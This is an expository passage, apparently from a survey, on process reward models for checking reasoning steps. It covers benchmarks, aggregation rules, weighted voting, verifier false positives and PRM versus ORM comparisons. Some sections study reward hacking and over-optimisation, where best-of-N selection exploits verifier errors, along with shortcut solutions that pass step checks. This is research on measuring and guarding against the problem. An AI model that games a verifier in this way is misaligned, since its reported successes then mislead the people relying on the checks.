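Before ProcessBench, researchers mostly tested a PRM by having it pick among several solutions and counting how often the chosen answer was right. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can give a PRM a higher score for missing errors. Suppose the only candidate solutions to the apple problem are B, which gets the right answer by a wrong method, and C, which makes a mistake in the last addition. A PRM that misses B's error picks B and gets full marks. A perfect PRM flags a step in both solutions, so it may well pick C and get no credit.

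Solutions to hard problems often contain a wrong step even when the final answer is right. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. This share is called the trace error. The solutions came from 2024 models, and today's models may have a lower trace error on the same problems.

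PRMs often miss a wrong step when the solution still reaches the right answer. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the original Math-Shepherd PRM identified the error 13.9% of the time, averaged over the four sets of problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K identified it 38.2% of the time, and the Qwen team's largest PRM did so 58.1% of the time.

Best-of-eight and ProcessBench can rank PRMs in opposite orders, as they did when the Qwen team compared PRMs trained on human, model-judge and Monte Carlo labels. The best-of-eight scores were within one percentage point, so their order could be partly due to chance. But such close scores also show a weakness of best-of-eight, because the PRMs trained on human and Monte Carlo labels differed by 16 points on ProcessBench.

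Song and colleagues found the same mismatch with seven other PRMs. They measured how well PRMScore predicted best-of-eight accuracy using Somers' D, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. The result was −0.05, which means the two were essentially unrelated. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven but the second-highest accuracy at choosing solutions.

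Zhang and colleagues also looked at where each PRM gave its lowest score. Developers often rate a whole solution by its lowest step score or by the product of all its step scores, so one very low score can decide the outcome. Four of the PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest scores were spread evenly over eight steps, the share would be 12.5%. The Qwen team's own PRMs had a much lower share than those four.

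Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers who tune a PRM for best-of-N push it towards judging answers, as an ORM does. The training labels may also contribute. Math-Shepherd, one of the four, learned to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which is often unclear until the answer appears. Either way, such a PRM gives less information about the reasoning than its step-by-step scores suggest. The distinction between the two types is already unclear. An ORM from the Qwen team scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several PRMs, when the researchers had it score partial solutions.

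Best-of-N is still a fair test of whether a PRM helps select right answers. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues that recognising right answers and finding wrong steps are different abilities, and that researchers should report both.

### Reworded solutions and swapped questions

Researchers can also test a PRM by changing a solution and seeing whether the score changes as it should. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this with two open PRMs, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen team, each with 7 billion weights. They used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench, then subtracted the old score from the new one.

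Rewording a solution or changing its length barely affected either PRM's score. For the vast majority of solutions, it moved by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a good result because many older reward models favoured longer text whatever its quality.

The PRMs' scores responded less reliably to changes that should have lowered them. When the researchers kept a solution but paired it with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM's score mostly stayed high. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen PRM's score often fell by the full 1.0 but hardly changed for many other solutions. Skywork's score changed less overall.

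Tiwari and colleagues suggest that PRMs may mainly detect fluent writing that resembles mathematical reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen PRM, which finds the exact first error in 55% to 72% of faulty solutions, depending on the part of ProcessBench. A more modest explanation is that it learned to check whether steps follow from each other, and that its training data included few or no sound solutions paired with the wrong question. Missing that mismatch would still be a serious weakness in use, because a generator can misread a problem and write a flawless solution to a different one.

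The errors that PRMs miss also matter when a system searches for high scores. Tiwari and colleagues show that optimising against a PRM can raise the scores it gives without raising accuracy. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), this happened with verifiers that tended to pass wrong steps but not with ones that were too strict.

### Code, science and law

Most PRMs are trained on mathematics, so developers need to know whether they work in other domains. The evidence for code is fairly encouraging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found that PRMs trained on mathematics performed about as well as those made for code generation.

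Verifiers can also learn to check the steps behind a program directly. In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,499 solutions to short programming problems, with the first wrong step marked in each faulty solution. Their step-trained verifiers often beat outcome reward models (ORMs) on this test. However, the models were small, with at most about 2 billion weights, and GPT-4o supplied the labels, so a verifier could be marked wrong for catching an error that GPT-4o had missed.

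The results for science are mixed. On the science and technology questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the Qwen team's largest PRM chose the right answer from eight solutions 81.1% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a vote. The Skywork PRM with 7 billion weights did so 67.7% of the time, below the vote. Like all best-of-N results, these figures count final answers, so they don't directly measure how well a PRM finds wrong steps.

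*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied solutions to frontier science questions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, avoiding the analysis the question was meant to test. For example, a solution might find a number by repeatedly halving an interval instead of doing the mathematical analysis. Every step in such a solution can be correct. A step checker flagged 85% of 109 shortcut solutions, but it also flagged 53% of 117 honest ones because it objected to small slips, some of which may have been real errors. The result shows that checking steps is a poor way to detect shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the checker judged the steps badly.

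*VersaPRM* reports that a PRM trained on several subjects improved on a plain vote by 7.9% on multiple-choice legal questions, while the Qwen team's mathematics PRM improved on it by 1.3%. This suggests that training on mathematics alone transfers poorly to law. The test again measured answers rather than steps. Legal arguments also often depend on judgments that competent lawyers dispute, so even expert step labels would be less certain than in mathematics.

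### Agent tasks

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands or searching for information. A step can be a single action, and judging it may require checking a file or website to see what happened. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that gathers such evidence before deciding whether an agent has met a list of criteria. On 411 criteria about how the agent worked, rather than what it produced, the verifier reached an F1 of 0.93 to 0.97 with four recent models.

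Step scores can also help an agent choose its next action. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a general model scored several possible actions at each step. With nine options instead of one, the success rate rose 7 points to 55.7% on TauBench and 4.5 points to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, which are both tests of agents.

Finding where a failed attempt went wrong seems harder. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) had models look for the decisive error in records of agents doing tasks such as putting pencils in a drawer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 both did much worse on the 53 records in which the agent got stuck repeating itself than on the other 257. In 46 of the 53, the agent's reasoning at the error began with the words "Repetitive loop", so the models missed errors that were explicitly stated in the record.

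These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A list of criteria specifies what the verifier should check, while a judge that reads a failed record must identify which of many actions caused the failure. A repeated action may be reasonable on its own and a mistake only because the agent has already tried it. Missing actions are even harder to identify, as Fan and colleagues found with TIPS, because no written step is clearly wrong.

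### Long chains that correct themselves

Reasoning models pose a different difficulty because they often correct their own mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake in step 3 of a chain of thought, identifies it in step 7, corrects it in step 8, and reaches the right final answer. Under ProcessBench's rules, a scorer should still report an error at step 3, even though a user who reads only the final answer would have no reason to reject the solution.

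Much of the theory behind PRMs assumes, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states, that once a partial solution contains an error, every continuation of it is also wrong. This makes sense for a finished proof, where the reader must accept every line, but not for a chain in which a later step withdraws a claim and replaces it. One alternative is to treat corrections as a separate kind of step. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) divides steps into ordinary reasoning, steps that report an error, and corrected versions of earlier steps. A PRM with these categories could check whether a later step had fixed each error.

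Repairs also distort Monte Carlo labels, which can count a wrong step as correct if the model later fixes it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model check the completion for such a repair and, if it finds one, relabel the original step as wrong. The new labels measure correctness better, but they don't determine how much a repaired error should lower the score of the whole chain.

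A PRM is more likely to wrongly reject a longer solution, even one without repairs. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it passes 92% of flawless eight-step solutions but only 37% of flawless 100-step solutions. Lowering the threshold for passing a step reduces these false alarms, but the PRM then misses more real errors.

Some developers avoid the problem by checking only a shorter account of the reasoning. Li and Zhu's hidden-state model ranked solutions much better when it read the final write-up than when it read the whole chain. *OPV* (2025) presents a verifier that checks a summary of a long chain instead of every line. The summary leaves out abandoned attempts and repaired mistakes, but the verifier can judge only what the summary includes. If the original chain makes an unsupported claim and the summary supplies a better argument for it, the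 verifier will miss the error. *OPV* also includes good results on ProcessBench, but the solutions there average about seven steps, so the results are little evidence about long chains.

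## Choosing among finished solutions

A PRM scores each step, but best-of-N needs one score per solution, so a program has to combine the step scores before it can rank solutions or weight their votes. The rule it uses to combine them can change which answer is chosen, and the best rule depends on what the PRM's scores mean.

### From step scores to a solution score

For a solution with step scores r₁ to r_T, the three most common rules are:

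- Product: r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T
- Minimum: the lowest of the step scores
- Last step: r_T

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. However, the product tends to favor short solutions. Four steps at 0.9 give 0.66 and ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, so the shorter solution wins even though each of its steps has a lower score. That is reasonable if the scores are accurate probabilities, but not if the PRM never gives a step more than 0.95. The minimum score depends less on length, but it doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful. Lightman and colleagues found that the two rules worked about equally well with their PRM, which they trained on human labels.

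Taking the product or the minimum of the step scores makes little sense for a PRM that estimates value, the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. Suppose that chance is 0.5 after the first step of a solution, 0.7 after the second and 0.9 after the last. The last score already estimates the probability that the solution is right. The product, 0.315, counts the early uncertainty again, and the minimum, 0.5, mostly reflects how hard the problem looked at the start.

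In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-eight tests, the last-step score chose right answers more often than the product or minimum for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. The order reversed for PRMs trained on labels from people or a model judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also found that the last-step score did poorly with human labels and much better with labels like Math-Shepherd's. It found that the product generally worked well for weighting votes and the minimum for best-of-N.

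Some rules give more weight to high scores. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that when the PRM was trained on automatically labeled data, the highest step score and the average odds, r/(1 − r) for a step with score r, worked better than the minimum and product. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 and a score of 0.4 has odds of 0.67, so one high-scoring step can outweigh several low-scoring ones. The minimum and product probably did worse because a PRM trained on such noisy labels gives some sound steps low scores, which strongly affect both measures.

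Another option is the geometric mean, the product raised to the power 1/T. It gives 0.9 for the four-step solution above and 0.95 for the ten-step one, so length alone no longer lowers the score. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for PRMs that check reasoning about images, and the geometric mean was the best or close to it in best-of-eight selection.

### Weighted voting

Best-of-N uses only the top-scoring solution. Weighted voting uses all of them and returns

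â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a),

where wᵢ is the score of solution i and aᵢ is its answer. Each answer receives the total score of the solutions that reach it, and the answer with the highest total wins. If every weight is the same, this is a plain vote.

With many samples, an answer's share of the total depends on how often the generator gives it and on the average score of those solutions. The right answer therefore wins if

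π_R · w_R > π_W · w_W

for every wrong answer, where π is an answer's frequency and w is its average score. Suppose the right answer appears in 30% of solutions with an average score of 0.8, and a wrong one appears in 50% with an average of 0.4. The right answer wins by 0.24 to 0.20, although it would lose a plain vote. If both had the same average score, the PRM would not help.

*SCAN* (2025) used minimum and last-step scores both to pick a single solution and to weight votes, and weighted voting gave better results. However, weighted voting can select a wrong answer even when the highest-scoring solution is correct, as a small change to the following example shows.

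### A worked example

Suppose a generator writes five three-step solutions to a problem whose right answer is 15. Three of them answer 12 and two answer 15.

| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.95 | 0.257 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
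| 4 | 15 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.648 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A plain vote returns 12 by three votes to two. Best-of-five with last-step scores also returns 12, because Solution 3 has the highest last score. Best-of-five with either the product or the minimum returns 15, because Solution 4 has the highest score under both. In a vote weighted by the products, 12 gets 0.324 + 0.320 + 0.257 = 0.90 and 15 gets 0.648 + 0.343 = 0.99, so 15 wins.

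All three solutions that answer 12 have a low score on the second step and a high score on the last. This can happen when the model makes a mistake and then calculates correctly from the wrong number. If the PRM scores each step's correctness given the earlier ones, the last score doesn't reflect the earlier mistake. If the PRM estimated value instead, a last score of 0.95 would mean that Solution 3 was very likely right, and choosing 12 would be reasonable.

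The weighted vote is close. One more solution like Solution 1 would raise the total for 12 to 1.22, and the vote would return the wrong answer, while best-of-N would still choose Solution 4. Weighting by the geometric mean also returns 12, by 2.01 to 1.57, because taking the cube root brings the weights closer together and makes the result more like a plain vote.

### Best-of-eight against voting

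A PRM is worth running only if it beats a majority vote, which needs no verifier. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs with voting on seven sets of mostly mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the PRMs ranked them by the product of their step scores.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Plain vote | 66.2% |
| Nine other open PRMs | 61.6% to 64.9% |
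| Qwen team's PRM, 7 billion weights | 67.6% |
| Qwen team's ORM, 72 billion weights | 68.9% |
| Qwen team's PRM, 72 billion weights | 69.3% |
| Coverage | 74.7% |

All nine other PRMs did worse than the vote. The comparison may be unfair to those trained on Monte Carlo labels, because the team's own experiments show that multiplying step scores is the wrong rule for them. The comparison also doesn't show how well the PRMs would have done at weighting votes, which combines their scores with the vote counts.

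Coverage, the ceiling for every method in the table, was 8.5 points above the vote. The larger Qwen PRM gained 3.1 of those points and the smaller one gained 1.4. Even a perfect verifier would have left about a quarter of the problems unsolved. Solving more of them would have required more samples or a better generator.

Coverage can overstate the room for improvement, especially on multiple-choice tests. Eight random guesses at a question with four options have a 90% chance of including the right answer at least once. Even a good verifier might have no sound basis for selecting that lucky guess.

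The largest PRM led an ORM of the same size by only 0.4 points, and the ORM scored higher on OlympiadBench (49.9% to 48.1%). Much of the benefit in this experiment may therefore have come from using a large, well-trained verifier rather than from scoring separate steps.

### Stronger generators

The Qwen generator dates from 2024 and does not write the long chains of thought that later reasoning models do. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the largest Qwen PRM on solutions from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, in *Is PRM Necessary?*, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. QwQ generated 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and at least one solution was right for 28 of them. Both the vote and the PRM chose the right answer for 23 problems. With eight solutions per problem, the PRM chose correctly for 22 and the vote for 23.

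Feng and colleagues then had each reasoning model grade its own solutions. Using these grades to choose among 64 solutions per problem, QwQ got 24 AIME 2025 problems right and DeepSeek-R1 got 25. Voting got 23 right for each model. The gains are only one or two problems, but they are consistent with the ProcessBench results, where both models were better than the PRM at finding wrong steps.

Weighting votes by a PRM's scores can still help a little. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) tested this with the smaller Qwen PRM on two reasoning models, using the same 64 solutions for each method and averaging over four runs. STEP, the paper's own scorer, is a small network that takes the generator's hidden states as input.

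| Generator and test | Plain vote | Weighted by PRM | Weighted by STEP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 68.1% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 75.8% |
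| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 67.1% | 66.4% | 68.5% |

The PRM improved on the vote in four of six cases, by at most 2.5 points, and did worse in one. Its training on short solutions may partly explain why it didn't do better. STEP did better in all six while using far less computation, but it needs access to the generator's internals.

Using a model to choose among attempts can help more on agent tasks, because two long attempts rarely match closely enough for a vote. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* used a general model to choose among complete attempts at the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench V2 and succeeded on 86.5% of them. The pooled attempts from the whole public leaderboard include at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks. That pool is much broader than the one the verifier chose from, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the verifier's mistakes.

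### The limit set by false positives

Coverage, the chance that at least one solution is correct, keeps rising as a generator writes more solutions. In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem in experiments that helped make repeated sampling popular. According to Liu and colleagues, coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The extra correct solutions are useful only if the verifier can recognize them.

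Consider a verifier that accepts or rejects each solution, and a program that keeps sampling until one is accepted. Let p be the share of the generator's solutions that are correct, t the rate at which the verifier accepts correct ones, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A random solution is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. An accepted solution is therefore correct with probability

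pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This formula does not include the number of samples, so drawing more samples doesn't make an accepted solution more likely to be right. It only raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one.

Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct solutions (t = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). If 20% of solutions are correct, an accepted one is correct with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If only 2% are correct, the probability falls to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. The program would then usually return a wrong answer, even though 100 samples contain at least one correct solution 87% of the time. Raising the probability to 90% without changing t would require lowering f to about 0.002.

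A verifier can also lower the chance of choosing a right solution. Feng and colleagues describe an olympiad problem that QwQ solved in only 3 of 64 attempts. When QwQ graded these attempts, it accepted 55, of which 2 were right, so an accepted solution was right 3.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% for one picked at random. DeepSeek-R1's grading did not help on this problem either. R1 solved it 19 times, or in 30% of its attempts, and accepted 39 solutions, of which 10, or 26%, were right. Feng and colleagues take R1's 26%, compared with QwQ's 3.6%, as a sign that R1 judges itself more reliably, but this comparison ignores how often each model was right to begin with. On a different problem, QwQ accepted 13 solutions, including the only 2 that were right, which raised the share of right solutions from 3% to 15%.

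*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) measured this limit for programming. It used the small sets of tests that come with two collections of programming tasks as verifiers, and much larger sets to check which accepted programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed because the small set contained only whole numbers.

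Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. For several of these models, a program that had passed the short tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. No amount of resampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that resampling can reach.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that later acceptances are less reliable. For any one problem, every sample is equally likely to be correct. Across a set of problems, though, the easy ones usually get a correct solution within a few attempts, so those still unsolved after that are mostly hard. They model Llama 3.1 8B by treating 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of solutions correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program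 accepted on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one accepted on the second attempt and 42% on the third.

Stopping and returning nothing can therefore be better. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. When the harm was set high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

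A proof checker such as Lean avoids this limit for formally stated theorems because it does not accept wrong proofs (f = 0). A low t only means that the program has to draw more samples.

### Over-optimisation

With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, accuracy on a single problem levels off as the number of samples grows. With best-of-N, it can also fall, because increasing N works like raising the score a solution needs to be accepted. The chosen solution usually comes from around the top 1/N of scores. A larger N helps if right solutions are more common there than slightly lower down, but hurts if the highest scores belong mostly to wrong solutions. Researchers call the second case over-optimisation or reward hacking, and it explains why accuracy fell beyond about 400 samples in the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues.

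Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right solution and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right solutions follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong solutions follow one with μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). For small n the mean matters most, but as n grows the standard deviation takes over. If right solutions score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The two maxima are about equal at

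n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If right solutions' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong solutions' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If the wrong solutions' standard deviation is only 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A small difference in spread can therefore go unnoticed with a few dozen samples and still ruin the results with thousands. PRM scores between 0 and 1 cannot follow a normal distribution, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but the result still depends on whether the right solutions' higher mean outweighs the wrong solutions' wider spread.

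Yano and colleagues scored Brown and colleagues' solutions with six reward models that rate whole solutions. Right solutions had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong solutions often varied more, a combination that leads to over-optimisation. Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early. They fit two normal curves to a problem's scores, assume that the curve with the higher mean represents right solutions, and stop sampling after passing the estimated n*. On problems where over-optimisation occurred, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on other problems, and it can fail if the higher-scoring group is actually the wrong solutions.

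A different calculation limits how far best-of-N can move away from the generator's usual output. Let u be the share of the generator's solutions that score lower than a given one. For a random solution, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of N solutions falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). Selection therefore multiplies a solution's probability by this factor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected solutions:

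log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because the average of log u for the best of N is −1/N. If some solutions have tied scores, the divergence can be smaller, so the formula is an upper bound in general. It is 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.2 for N = 10,000.

The factor N·u^(N−1) is more informative about the risk than the bound, which grows slowly but doesn't distinguish improvement from harm. The factor never exceeds N, so selection can make a solution at most N times as likely. Suppose the generator writes a wrong solution with a perfect score once in 10,000 samples. Such a solution appears in less than 0.1% of sets of eight, about 0.6% of sets of 64, and 63% of sets of 10,000. Over-optimisation is therefore mainly a risk at very large N, unless misleading high scores are common.

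Weighted voting reduces this danger because one misjudged solution adds only its own score to the total for its answer. It helps less when many solutions share the same mistake. Liu and colleagues describe two other remedies. One, QAlign, uses a random process guided by the reward instead of searching for the highest score. The other gives less weight to solutions with high but uncertain scores.

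### The cost of checking

Discriminative PRMs take little compute to run, but generative PRMs take much more because they write out their reasoning. If a generative PRM writes a critique of each step, checking 64 ten-step solutions takes 640 critiques, or 2,560 if it writes four per step and averages the results. Work by Singhi and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, suggests that generating more solutions can use compute more efficiently than running a generative verifier.

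*GICA* (Amiri, Venktesh V and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of checks by treating selection as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on the bad ones. Each solution is a machine, and each call to the verifier is a play that gives a noisy estimate of the solution's quality. Solutions that do badly in their first few checks need no more, so most calls can go to close contenders. GICA also shares information between related steps in different solutions, so checking one can improve the estimate for another.

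On three sets of mathematics problems, GICA was as accurate as checking every step of every solution. It used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing bandit methods and ran 4.5 times faster. Those methods already skip some checks, so the reduction compared with checking every step should be larger. GICA does not correct the verifier's mistakes, so if the verifier reliably accepts a wrong step, GICA will accept it too.

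*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) also reduces verifier calls by checking selectively. The method first discards impossible steps using fixed rules. It then ranks the rest with a learned score that takes little compute, and calls the verifier mostly where that ranking is uncertain. On MATH, it was more accurate than best-of-N or voting and used 44% fewer verifier calls.

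Comparing solutions in pairs can be more accurate than scoring them one at a time, but it takes more computation. In *CAPS*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that the verifier must read two complete solutions for every judgment. Comparing every pair among 20 solutions takes 190 judgments, and the verifier reads each solution 19 times.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses a tournament with fewer comparisons. It arranges the N solutions in a random circle and compares each with its neighbors. Every solution appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference the verifier has for one position. The k solutions that do best become pivots, and the verifier compares them with each other and with all the rest. The total is

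N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. With 20 solutions and three pivots, that is 74 instead of 190.

The method also makes finer distinctions between solutions. An ordinary model judge that writes a single whole-number score gave both solutions the same score in 27% of pairs from Terminal-Bench. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 15 and 40% to 16, the result is 15.4, which can break a tie with a solution that scores exactly 15. Using 20 score levels instead of one raised the share of pairs that the verifier ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

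## Judging steps compared with judging answers

Labeling a solution with an answer key takes almost no work, while labeling its steps requires people, many extra completions or another model. A PRM therefore has to choose noticeably better solutions than an ORM to be worth the extra work. The first two large comparisons, at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, produced seemingly conflicting results on whether it does.

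### Word problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of verifier on GSM8K. They trained a generator with 70 billion weights on the dataset's worked solutions, then kept it fixed and sampled 96 solutions to each test problem. They chose among these with a plain vote, an ORM or a PRM.

The researchers measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems answered incorrectly, and trace error, which is the share of solutions with correct answers that contain at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, two people checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers for each method.

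| Method | Trace error | Range across raters | Final-answer error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain vote | 11.4% | 4.8% to 18.0% | 22.3% |
| ORM | 4.4% | 0.6% to 8.3% | 14.8% |
| PRM | 3.5% | 0.5% to 6.5% | 14.1% |

The low end of each range counts only solutions that both raters found faulty, and the high end counts those that at least one rater found faulty. The raters gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

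Both verifiers gave much better answers than the vote, but the results don't show that the PRM was better than the ORM. The PRM led by about nine of the 1,319 test problems on final answers and about two of 200 solutions on trace error.

Part of the drop in trace error comes from how the system picked the solution to return. After a plain vote, it returned a random solution from those that reached the winning answer. With a verifier, it weighted the votes by score and returned the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. If both methods chose 9 for the apple problem, the system might return Solution B after a plain vote but would return Solution A with a good verifier.

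An ORM can learn to judge steps even though it is trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues had both verifiers give a score after every step. The ORM's scores agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a correct step gets the label "wrong" if a later mistake leads to a wrong answer, and the verifier cannot predict that mistake. But the pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at the last step, where the verifier had the whole solution as input. They suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning may lead to a good result more often.

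The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of step labels. The researchers had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM instead of from the original language model. The ORM had learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 in total. The experiment therefore shows that adding a small number of step labels to an ORM helped very little. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which neither verifier had trained on, the PRM had a final-answer error of 67.7%, compared with 65.4% for the ORM and 67.6% for the vote.

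The PRM's scores helped the system decide when not to answer. When it answered only the 70% of GSM8K problems with the highest scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

The generator's training affected trace error more than the choice of verifier did. A generator trained only on whether its final answers were right still had a trace error of 12.4% after ORM reranking. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses 6 a day. The generator's solution correctly multiplied 6 by 2, but the stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day".

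### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. They built the generator and both verifiers from GPT-4. They trained the PRM on PRM800K and the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, graded by their final answers. The generator then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each verifier picked one solution per problem.

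The PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a plain vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over the ORM at about 8%, which would put the ORM at about 72%. On the easiest fifth of problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, a sign of over-optimisation that the PRM did not show.

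When the problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, only about 0.1% of the generator's 1,860 solutions, or about two, were right, and the PRM ranked a right one first. But it missed some subtle mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The PRM accepted a solution that counted five ways for the bags to end up with matching contents, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either.

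The GPT-4 comparison was not fully fair, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The ORM had about ten times as many, sampled at random, while the PRM's were mostly convincing wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which three verifiers learned from exactly the same solutions. The large PRM stood in for human labellers, and only the labels differed:

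- **Answer check:** one label per solution, based on the answer key.
- **Whole-solution judgment:** one label per solution, "right" only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- **Step judgments:** the large PRM's label for each step up to the first error.

The answer check labels Solution B "right". If the large PRM detects the mistake, the whole-solution label is "wrong", and the step labels also show that the mistake is in step 1.

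When the verifiers chose among 500 solutions per problem, the one trained on step labels did best at every training-set size. The one trained on whole-solution judgments did noticeably better than the one trained on answer checks. Step labels therefore seem to help both by not rewarding faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and by showing where a solution goes wrong. If a 20-step solution is only labeled wrong, the verifier has to infer which step is faulty.

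This is the strongest evidence in either paper that step labels are better than answer checks on the same set of solutions. It doesn't show that they are better for the same budget, since a developer could buy many more answer checks for the price of one set of human step labels. The step labels also came from a model, which probably applied its standards more consistently than a group of people would.

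Lightman and colleagues also tested the GPT-4 verifiers on AP exams, which are for US high-school students taking college-level courses, and on the AMC, a mathematics competition. These exams came out after the researchers had collected the generator's original training data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Plain vote | ORM | PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
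| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
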